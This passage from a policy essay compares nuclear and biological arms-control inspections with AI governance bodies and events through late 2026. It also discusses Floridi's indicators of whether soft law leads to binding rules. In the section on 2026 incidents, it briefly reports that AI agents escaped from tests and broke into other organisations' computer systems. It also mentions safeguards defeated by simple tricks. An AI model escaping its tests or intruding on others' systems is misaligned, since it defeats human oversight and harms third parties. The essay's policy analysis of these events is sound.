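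Bolton did offer alternatives. He wanted every country to make germ weapons a crime under its own law, adopt strict rules for securing dangerous organisms, and accept international investigators after a suspicious outbreak if the UN secretary general requested an investigation. These investigations would have been a real but limited international power, since they would normally have begun only after something had gone wrong. Most of his other proposals depended on national governments or voluntary cooperation.

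Meier, in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*, reports that at the end of the conference Bolton went beyond rejecting the draft and demanded an end to the protocol talks themselves. Most other members, including many American allies, wanted to continue them, and the conference had to adjourn for 11 months to avoid a breakdown.

The United States did not later propose a tougher protocol. Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* describes how the Obama administration also declined to revive the talks, because it thought a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. Five years after the rejection, the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) still called a permanent organisation to monitor compliance an "essential goal", but none exists today.

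Even if the United States had supported the draft, the talks could have failed over other countries' demands. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to end existing controls on exports of biological equipment in return for accepting a protocol. It is therefore uncertain whether, or when, countries would have agreed on one without the American rejection.

In AI policy, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could say that voluntary testing creates false security and that governments should adopt a treaty instead. A government that wants no limits could make the same complaint and then adopt nothing. Listeners cannot tell from the complaint alone which outcome the speaker wants, and it may be sincere in both cases.

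Inspection also depends on the physical signs that a dangerous programme leaves. If Miotti is right that governments could monitor a ban on superintelligence through data centres and chip suppliers, AI would be easier to inspect than biology. But if developers could one day do the same work with ordinary equipment, AI inspectors would face the problem that Lacey described.

### What inspectors in Iraq were allowed to see

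Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later accepted IAEA inspections. The agency's standard agreement required a country to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors then checked the records, counted the fuel and examined seals and cameras to make sure that no material had gone missing.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency normally went to Iraq about twice a year, mostly to the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They visited the places where Iraq had declared material but not the other buildings on the site. The agency could legally request a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never done so to look for secret activities at an undeclared site.

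Governments set these limits deliberately when they negotiated the standard agreement in the early 1970s. West Germany, Japan and others with large nuclear industries did not want inspectors to disrupt their plants or learn their commercial secrets. Governments would have been unlikely to accept a much more intrusive system at the time.

Year after year, the inspectors correctly found that Iraq's declared material was where it should be, but this was easy to misread as meaning that Iraq had no weapons programme. In 1990 the head of the agency's safeguards department, which was responsible for inspections, publicly praised Iraq's cooperation. A voluntary AI test could be misread in a similar way, because it covers the model a developer submits but not any it withholds.

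In 1981, just after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, an agency inspector named Roger Richter resigned and warned the US Senate that the inspections could not prevent Iraq from using its reactor to make material for weapons. The agency's director general replied that Iraq had met its obligations. Richter was worried about plutonium from the reactor, and Iraq later concentrated on secretly enriching uranium instead. But he was right that the system depended too much on what Iraq chose to declare.

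After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open every relevant site to inspectors. They found a nuclear weapons programme that employed thousands of people and had cost billions of dollars. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Iraq was also developing centrifuges and had built a centre for designing weapons. At Tuwaitha itself, scientists had worked secretly in buildings that inspectors did not visit before the war.

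A defector's revelations in 1995 led Iraq to admit that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash programme to build one bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were supposed to protect. The agency checked this fuel in November 1990 and found it all in place. Iraq planned to use it between inspections, and might have turned it into bomb material before anyone noticed. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

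### Why both sides claim Iraq

Critics of weak international bodies see Iraq as the clearest case of inspections that produced false reassurance. Iraq had a good reputation while it was breaking the rules, and the inspectors' reports gave other governments little reason to demand better inspections. The failure came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If it had not invaded, it might have acquired a nuclear bomb within a few years.

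Defenders of standing bodies emphasise that governments kept the agency after 1991 and gave it more power. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and the agency soon began taking dust samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear work. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that countries can add to their existing agreements.

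| | Standard agreement, as applied in Iraq before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts such as centrifuge tubes, and exports of nuclear equipment |
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | Also any building on a declared nuclear site, and other places where they need to resolve a question |
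| Notice for the wider access | Not applicable | Usually 24 hours, or as little as two when inspectors are already on the site |
| Main question | Is any declared material missing? | Is the country also hiding something? |

This was a substantial escalation, and it took about six years. Creating a new inspectorate would surely have taken longer, because the agency already had trained inspectors, laboratories and binding agreements with dozens of countries. No AI body has inspectors or binding agreements. Iraq shows that governments can strengthen an existing inspectorate after a scandal, which is easier than turning a discussion forum into one.

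The reform also left gaps, because the Additional Protocol applies only in countries that agree to it. More than 140 had done so by 2025, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, had not. In 1993 North Korea defied even the agency's older powers by refusing a special inspection, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is harder to say whether the inspections before 1991 delayed this reform. They made the weakness harder to see, and the agency dismissed Richter's warning a decade before it acted. But few governments in the 1980s wanted tougher inspections of their own industries. Without the agency, Iraq would probably have had no inspections at all, rather than better ones.

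The inspectors' reports only partly explain why other governments missed the programme. American and Israeli intelligence services did not rely on the agency and suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, yet they also overlooked most of the work at Tarmiya. Western companies sold Iraq useful equipment because the sales were profitable and because their governments favoured Iraq in its war with Iran. Iraq's clean record with the inspectors may have made those sales easier to defend.

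The period of false confidence thus gave Iraq years to buy equipment and train scientists. It also damaged the agency's credibility when its reports mattered again. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that sending inspectors back to Iraq could give "false comfort", this time in a case for confronting Iraq rather than for a stronger inspectorate. The inspectors returned that November, and in March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Cheney dismissed the finding, citing the agency's earlier failures in Iraq.

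The United States and its allies invaded days later. The Bush administration had other reasons for war and might not have believed any inspectors, so the old failure was at most one influence on the decision. But American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. They also found no sign of a germ weapons programme after 1996, although Bolton had told the 2001 conference that its existence was "beyond dispute".

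## What happened to the demand for AI controls after 2023

The AI bodies have a much shorter history than nuclear inspection, but the three or so years from the Bletchley Park summit to December 2026 are long enough to check some of each side's predictions. If modest bodies reassure people, officials are likely to cite them when declining to legislate, and public demand for regulation is likely to fall after governments create them. If modest bodies make escalation easier, governments are likely to turn to them when something goes wrong, as something did in the summer of 2026.

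### Officials who pointed to a modest body instead of a law

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who started the AI summits, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the first summit at Bletchley. In the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said the government would build up its ability to test models instead.

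Sunak was postponing legislation. In February 2024 his government wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI "once understanding of risk has matured", and much of the institute's job was to provide that understanding. Studying the risks first is sensible if a law follows, but a government can give the same reason for waiting every year.

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, so the modest arrangement gave him a starting point for stronger rules. But the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported that ministers had held it back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and that they later wanted a broader bill that also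 covered copyright. Neither reason required ministers to believe that the institute had the risk under control.

In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of the planned binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They suggested that the codes could follow principles the G7 had recently agreed. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act imposes legal duties on developers of these models. France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect, so they would probably have opposed the rules even without the G7 principles.

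In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. He wrote that regulation should rest on evidence, and noted that the American AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national security risks. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Like John Bolton in 2001, he used the false-reassurance argument against a binding measure.

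Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks, so the law turned a voluntary pledge into a legal requirement. But the law is weaker than the bill he vetoed. He had also given several reasons for the veto besides the institute's work.

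In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for voluntarily sharing their models with the federal government for testing. But in July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the most recent agreement that might serve as a substitute for stronger AI controls. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation, and according to the Associated Press, Trump said that the companies would "self-police". He had already rejected any international scheme to govern AI a week earlier, in his speech to the UN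 General Assembly, so the accord cannot have led him to adopt that position, though it may help him defend it.

These cases show that politicians and companies use modest measures as an argument against binding ones, as Dimitrov observed in forest talks. They are weaker evidence of delay, since none clearly shows a leader dropping a stronger plan because of a modest body. Newsom's veto comes closest, but he gave enough other objections in his veto message to explain the decision.

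### How "safety" disappeared from the names

Britain called the 2023 Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. Six months later in Seoul, the hosts gave innovation and inclusion equal places on the agenda with safety. France held an AI Action Summit in 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

Governments made one fairly specific promise about safety at Seoul. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that the signatories planned to identify severe risks, such as a model that evades human oversight or helps someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and to develop thresholds for them before the Paris summit. They also gave the new safety institutes the job of sharing test data and working towards compatible guidelines. The Paris summit ended without any thresholds.

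At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity." The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. British officials objected on different grounds, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The British and American AI safety institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the Commerce Department also told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The network changed its name in December.

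This weakens the case for standing bodies more than a failure to grow stronger would have. Their defenders hope that a testing institute will one day help enforce international limits, but the American one now has instructions to resist some kinds of foreign regulation. Keeping the institute did not preserve its purpose, though its staff and skills remain and a later administration could give them different instructions.

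These changes are hard to attribute to false reassurance, because the people who made them did not claim that the summits had brought AI under control. Vance argued that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump had already revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That ended the legal duty, although the voluntary institute survived. This outcome fits the third view, since a change in political will altered both.

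Campaigners, meanwhile, kept asking for more controls. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, used the UN General Assembly in September 2025 to demand international red lines by the end of 2026. This was close to what governments had set out to do in Seoul 16 months earlier. The campaign's page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now claims over 300 prominent supporters and more than 90 organisations. By December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such limits.

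### Whether public demand fell

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and before the first summit, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The two-point fall from 2023 to 2025 is within ordinary survey error.

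A different American survey fits the reassurance theory better. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024, and was still 31 per cent in 2025. The drop came in the same year as the Bletchley summit and the founding of the American institute. But millions of people also tried chatbots that year, and many found them useful or at least harmless. That experience seems more likely to have changed their minds than the summit.

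Neither question measures demand for regulation, because a person can think AI does more good than harm and still want strict rules for it, as most people do for aircraft.

Britain offers a better test, because it hosted the first summit, at Bletchley, and founded one of the best-known institutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed the British public about a year before the summit and again about a year after. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 per cent.

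So demand rose in the country where false reassurance was most likely to lower it. The summit may still have reassured some people, because chatbots became common between the two surveys and may have raised demand by more than the summit lowered it. But any effect of reassurance was too small to offset everything else that was happening. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll showed that American voters also still prefer compulsory controls.

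General Assembly speeches also provide a rough measure of governments' attention to AI. In an interview before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches in 2026, compared with nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017 (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites an earlier UN count for 2026 of 128 out of 194 statements.

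On either count, mentions more than doubled in the year after the General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Some of these leaders wanted cheaper access to AI rather than limits on it, so the figure overstates the demand for controls. The increase still suggests that governments had not concluded that AI was being handled adequately.

### The incidents of 2026 and the September call

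Governments had started to worry about the newest models before anything went badly wrong. At their June summit in Evian, G7 leaders pledged closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models.

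Then, over the summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computer systems.

The UN's scientific panel published its first yearly report in July, before investigators had worked out what had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It followed up on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, with a brief on the attack, which warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". In this case, a modest body added to the alarm instead of giving the false reassurance that critics fear. The panel could produce the brief in about two months because its forty experts were already working together.

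On the same day, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal to companies and governments. It is the closest that a large group of governments has come to asking for stronger action. The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
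2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

News reports differed on how many countries had signed. The Greek report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026) and some others gave the number as 22. The Finnish text lists 22 people, but two of them are Finnish, the president and the prime minister, and another is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, which is also the figure in the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland,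 2026). Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers rather than their leaders.

The number grew to 21 countries and the Commission a day later (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and to 32 states and the Commission by 20 November (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

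An institution that could enable verification would be stronger than any existing AI body. But the signatories asked UN members only to "explore" creating one, and did not say where the thresholds should be or what would happen to a company that crossed them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would have to negotiate all of this. InfoCom adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause.

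Stubb told Politico that he personally favoured a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He left its form open so that governments with doubts about the UN would not reject the whole idea. Støre also hoped to use the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 as smaller forums. Both men seem to have shared Downs's doubts about universal forums.

The United States and China, which have the leading developers, did not sign. Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). By that reasoning, the absence of the two countries where most of the risk originates is a serious gap.

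Some critics feared that the appeal itself would waste time. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that he wanted Europe and the United States to enforce their existing laws on hacking and AI, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. Aguirre also asked countries to act through their own laws, by licensing developers and stopping work on the most dangerous capabilities. These critics compare the appeal with immediate national enforcement, while the debate about modest bodies usually compares them with a treaty. National enforcement would be quicker than either, at least where a government is willing.

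### The Security Council and the two AI powers

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, organised the meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Council they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

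Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reports that China took the opposite position. China's support for global governance does not show which limits it would accept for its own developers.

Kratsios's remark fits poorly with the theory that weak forums protect governments from pressure. If he thought talks would satisfy the public and lead nowhere, he would have had little reason to warn the Council about where they might lead. He evidently thought discussion could develop into something stronger. He may be wrong, but opponents of binding limits have good reason to think hard about how such limits might arise.

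The United States was more willing to talk to China alone. Senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, and after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping they announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular dialogue. This could matter more than anything at the UN, because it involves both leading AI powers. The two governments did not need any of the modest bodies to arrange it, since they had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and could use ordinary diplomatic contacts for the rest.

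### Bridgetown

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. Global Issues reported beforehand that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected, along with ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of the testing institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel.

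António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the close of the summit, he told reporters that it had called on member states to begin discussions on a framework, a more modest request (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue that deadline.

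According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, Guterres wants the framework to include common approaches to testing and basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry out these measures alone. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said, but something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

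The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly concerns money and capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the document urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the document contains no firm funding commitments, and there was no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised anything.

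The toughest proposals came from leaders who wanted to set conditions on access to their markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a government buying an AI system should be able to require the right to switch it off as a condition of the sale. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX.

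Both proposals resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. Barbados could not put much pressure on a large developer by itself, but the European Union could. Neither proposal needs the consent of the United States or China, which was unusual among the ideas of that autumn.

The table compares the four main steps.

| Step in 2026 | What it reused | What it added | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
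| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | The General Assembly's yearly gathering; ideas about thresholds and testing from the AI summits | A request to explore an institution for standards, verification and emergency meetings | The United States and China; at the launch also Britain, France, Italy and Poland |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | A UN body founded in 1945 | The Council's first meeting on the safety risks of highly capable AI, but no binding decision | Neither AI power stayed away, but the United States opposed global governance |
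| US–China announcement, late September | Existing diplomatic contacts, including talks in 2024 | A channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | All other countries |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | The UN's ability to convene; experts from the scientific panel and the testing institutes | A request for a risk management framework within a year | Both AI powers had planned to take part, but neither is known to have made a commitment |

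### Separating the bodies from the incidents

The incidents and the warnings from AI companies explain most of the new demand. Gill told Goldberg that concern over models that had hacked into websites led to the Bridgetown summit. Støre said he launched the September call in response to worries expressed by people in AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call itself mentions the incidents and the warnings. It welcomes other recent initiatives but does not give a summit declaration or panel report as its reason.

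The timing supports this account. The summits and testing institutes had existed for years before September 2026, and governments were losing interest in safety for most of that period, so the bodies' existence alone is unlikely to explain what changed in the summer of 2026. Some of the change may have begun earlier, as the G7's June statement suggests, but concern about what new models could do also explains that.

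The bodies contributed more to what governments did next, though less than their defenders might hope. Governments could have used General Assembly week and the Security Council without any AI body, but they would not have had the panel's brief or the institutes' staff, who know how to test models. If governments write a common framework for testing, they can begin with the network's guidance on making results comparable.

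The institutes also gave governments an easy way to cooperate. Britain, which had not joined Norway's call at its launch, agreed with Norway on 12 November to share methods for testing AI through its AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement creates no legal obligations. The arrangement could prepare both countries for verification, or it could let Britain show willingness to cooperate without supporting a new institution.

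In September, Støre, Stubb and the other signatories asked governments to explore an institution that could enable verification. By November, the UN was promoting a framework that was neither a treaty nor regulation. This change is the best evidence for delay. Gill expects work on the framework to continue at the Global Dialogue in May 2027, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. A government that wants to avoid a decision can now ask everyone to wait for each meeting in turn, much as Rowan's fragmenters would.

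But the organisers also had a simpler reason to aim low, because the United States had just told the Security Council that it would not accept global governance. A more ambitious summit would probably have failed even if there had been no Global Dialogue to wait for. The signatories also do not seem to have thought that the UN process made their own proposal unnecessary. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded their call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Another 12 states signed the request for a stronger institution while the UN was preparing its softer framework.

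## How to tell a first step from a substitute

An official deciding whether to support the UN's proposed framework cannot wait twenty years to see its effects. If a modest body's design determines whether it speeds up or delays stronger action, she could look for features that favor stronger action while diplomats are still drafting the framework. She could also ask for changes that would make people less likely to overestimate the body.

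### Floridi's four indicators

Floridi gives the most specific list of such features. It builds on his distinction between iterative and substitutive soft law. Whether a document led towards binding rules or took their place is easier to see afterwards than in advance, so he suggests looking for four things in a draft:

1. A sunset clause, which ends the arrangement on a set date, or a review clause, which makes members reconsider it.
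2. A statement that the document prepares for a binding instrument, with a timeline.
3. Specific duties for identifiable actors, rather than general principles for everyone.
4. Monitoring or reporting obligations, however slight.

Each of these makes it harder for a government to do nothing without anyone noticing. A review requires it to defend the existing arrangement on a known date, and a timeline lets campaigners show that the government is late. Named duties and regular reports help outsiders see who has failed to do what.

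Floridi thinks a document with none of these four features is almost certainly a substitute for stronger action. A document with all four may still fail to produce it if political will collapses, so he calls the features necessary but not sufficient.

The table applies the indicators to the main AI declarations and to the UN panel. Only the last column gives his verdicts. He checks the New Delhi summit against each indicator but gives looser reasons for the other summits, so most of the remaining entries are based on his test but are not his own findings.

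| Instrument | Sunset or review | Link to a binding instrument, with a timeline | Duties for named actors | Monitoring or reporting | Floridi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No, only a plan to meet again in 2024 | No | No | No, only a request that developers be transparent | Substitutive |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | No, though governments planned to develop risk thresholds before the next summit | Partly: tasks for the testing institutes | No, though companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks | Substitutive |
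| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Substitutive on all four |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Yes: a report on progress within five years | No | Partly: an OECD committee must monitor progress | Yes | Arguably iterative |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2025 | Partly: the UN's wider digital agreement comes up for review in 2027 | No | Only for the panel itself | Yearly reports on AI, but no monitoring of governments or companies | None on these indicators |

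Floridi judges the UN panel by three other criteria. He thinks it combines knowledge from different fields fairly well but has no mandate to set rules and no way to attach consequences to what it says.

The OECD principles count against his claim that the indicators are necessary. He treats them as the one probable success, because OECD members review one another's policies and EU legislators drew on the principles when writing the AI Act. But the principles did not announce a binding instrument or a date for one. If that indicator were necessary, the principles could not count as iterative.

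Some of the entries are also debatable. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they manage dangerous capabilities, which gives no particular actor a duty. The Seoul pledges are harder to classify because they came from named companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, as SecurityWeek reported. But the companies made them separately from the ministers' statement, and no government promised to enforce them.

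The November 2026 call from Bridgetown includes Guterres's one-year target for a risk management framework. Governments could meet that target without coming any closer to a binding rule, even though it looks like a timeline for stronger action. Berliner Zeitung reports that Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model. The proposed independent evaluations might still satisfy the monitoring indicator, but governments would first have to decide who evaluates whom.

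The Dumfries House Principles are easier to judge. King Charles III launched these ten principles for AI companies in London on 4 December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. They also say that developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but do not specify each one's share. The principles fail the test of a link to binding rules, though nobody is presenting them as a step towards a treaty.

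### How the indicators would have done in the past

In 1985, the governments that agreed the Vienna Convention on ozone also called for talks aimed at a protocol in 1987, and the Montreal Protocol followed on schedule, as the indicators would suggest. The 1963 test ban treaty named ending all nuclear tests as a goal but set no deadline, and a comprehensive treaty took another 33 years. The UN Forum on Forests would also have looked promising by these indicators, because its founders promised to consider a legal framework within five years and invited countries to report, but it never produced binding limits.

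Floridi could answer that the Forum merely lacked political will, since he never claimed that the indicators guarantee success. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a bigger problem for his test. Its 1948 text has no review clause, timeline, named duties or reporting system. By his test it was almost certainly a substitute, but in 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two binding covenants based on it. In a separate part of the 1948 resolution, the Assembly had asked for a covenant, though without a deadline. An observer therefore has to look at what governments agreed alongside a declaration as well as the declaration itself.

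A review clause may achieve little, as an earlier AI initiative shows. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) promised a review within three years of the panel's launch to decide whether and how to adjust it. The panel opened in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. The merger may have been a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it did not bring binding limits closer.

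Floridi's best example is data protection, where he says guidelines became law because of a dominant regulator, a specific event that prompted action and a clearly defined subject. Negotiators cannot write any of these into a declaration. He even suspects that this step-by-step route may not be available for AI at the international level. If so, the indicators can help people recognise a substitute but will rarely help them build a first step.

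### Making a weak body harder to misread

A body that never leads to binding rules does less harm if people understand how little it controls. In the model of delay, this understanding reduces *r*, the reassurance effect.

A body can do this by stating the limits of each check next to its result. The International Atomic Energy Agency has done so since its failure in Iraq. For some countries, its yearly statement on inspections concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency extends that conclusion to *all* nuclear material only where a country has accepted the Additional Protocol and inspectors have found no sign of hidden work. A careful reader can therefore see whether the agency has looked for undeclared activity. An AI institute could similarly write that it tested one version of a model for five days, without the tools that customers would use, and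 did not check whether the developer had stronger models.

In the carbon tax experiment, respondents who learned how little a nudge would achieve supported the tax more, which suggests that this could work. But they read the warning just before they answered. A newspaper reader may see only that a government tested a model, so the limit needs to be in the headline finding, not in an appendix.

Testers could also disclose when developers refuse them access and when models fail tests. Britain's institute did part of this in May 2024, when it reported that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of all five models it had examined. It identified the models only by colour. The public learned that safeguards were weak, but customers could not tell which product was worst and legislators could not tell which company to question.

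Refusals to be tested are safer to publish than test failures because they don't tell an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. An institute could list every major model release and mark whether the institute had access before release, after release or not at all. Developers with good safeguards would then have a reason to accept testing, since it would distinguish them from rivals. As more of them accepted, staying out would look worse. But refusing would only hurt a company if somebody cared about the list, such as large customers, insurers or legislators.

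The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture uses publicity more sparingly. It visits prisons and police stations and keeps its reports confidential until the government agrees to release them. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, two-thirds of the committee's members can vote to make a public statement. Most governments now agree to publication, so the threat of publicity has not driven them away. But the committee made four public statements about Chechnya between 2001 and 2019, and reports of torture there continued. The committee also has a treaty right to enter places of detention, while the AI institutes have no comparable right to see a model.

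Third, the body could report regularly on the gap between the risk and anyone's ability to control it. The UN panel has begun to do something similar. In July it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Guterres repeated the finding in Bridgetown (Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). He had also warned in September that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

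These warnings make it hard to accuse the UN of claiming to have AI under control. The panel compares safeguards with the technology, but it could say more about institutions. Each year it could list the information it wanted from companies but did not get, and the serious risks that no international body has the power to reduce. Its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, but it could report that a power is missing without recommending that anyone create it.

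However, a report that describes the same gap every year might lose its audience, even if it gives nobody false reassurance. Floridi cites the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who found that people respond less to repeated warnings when no consequences follow. This puts Floridi's two worries in conflict, because correcting the public's misplaced confidence may make well-informed people more cynical.

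The American National Transportation Safety Board avoids some of this fatigue by requiring answers. It investigates accidents but cannot impose safety rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days, and the Board publicly grades the reply. The Board says recipients adopt more than four-fifths of its recommendations. This suggests that a body with no power to regulate can still have influence by being candid. But airlines already want to prevent crashes, and a separate regulator can compel them to act, while an international AI panel has no comparable authority to back it.

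### What candour can cost

An institute that publicly embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model. Governments can also retaliate against inspectors. In June 2025, after a critical report by its inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran accused the agency of paving the way for the attacks and suspended cooperation with it. The bombing was probably the main reason for the suspension, but the agency still lost much of its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme when monitoring was most needed.

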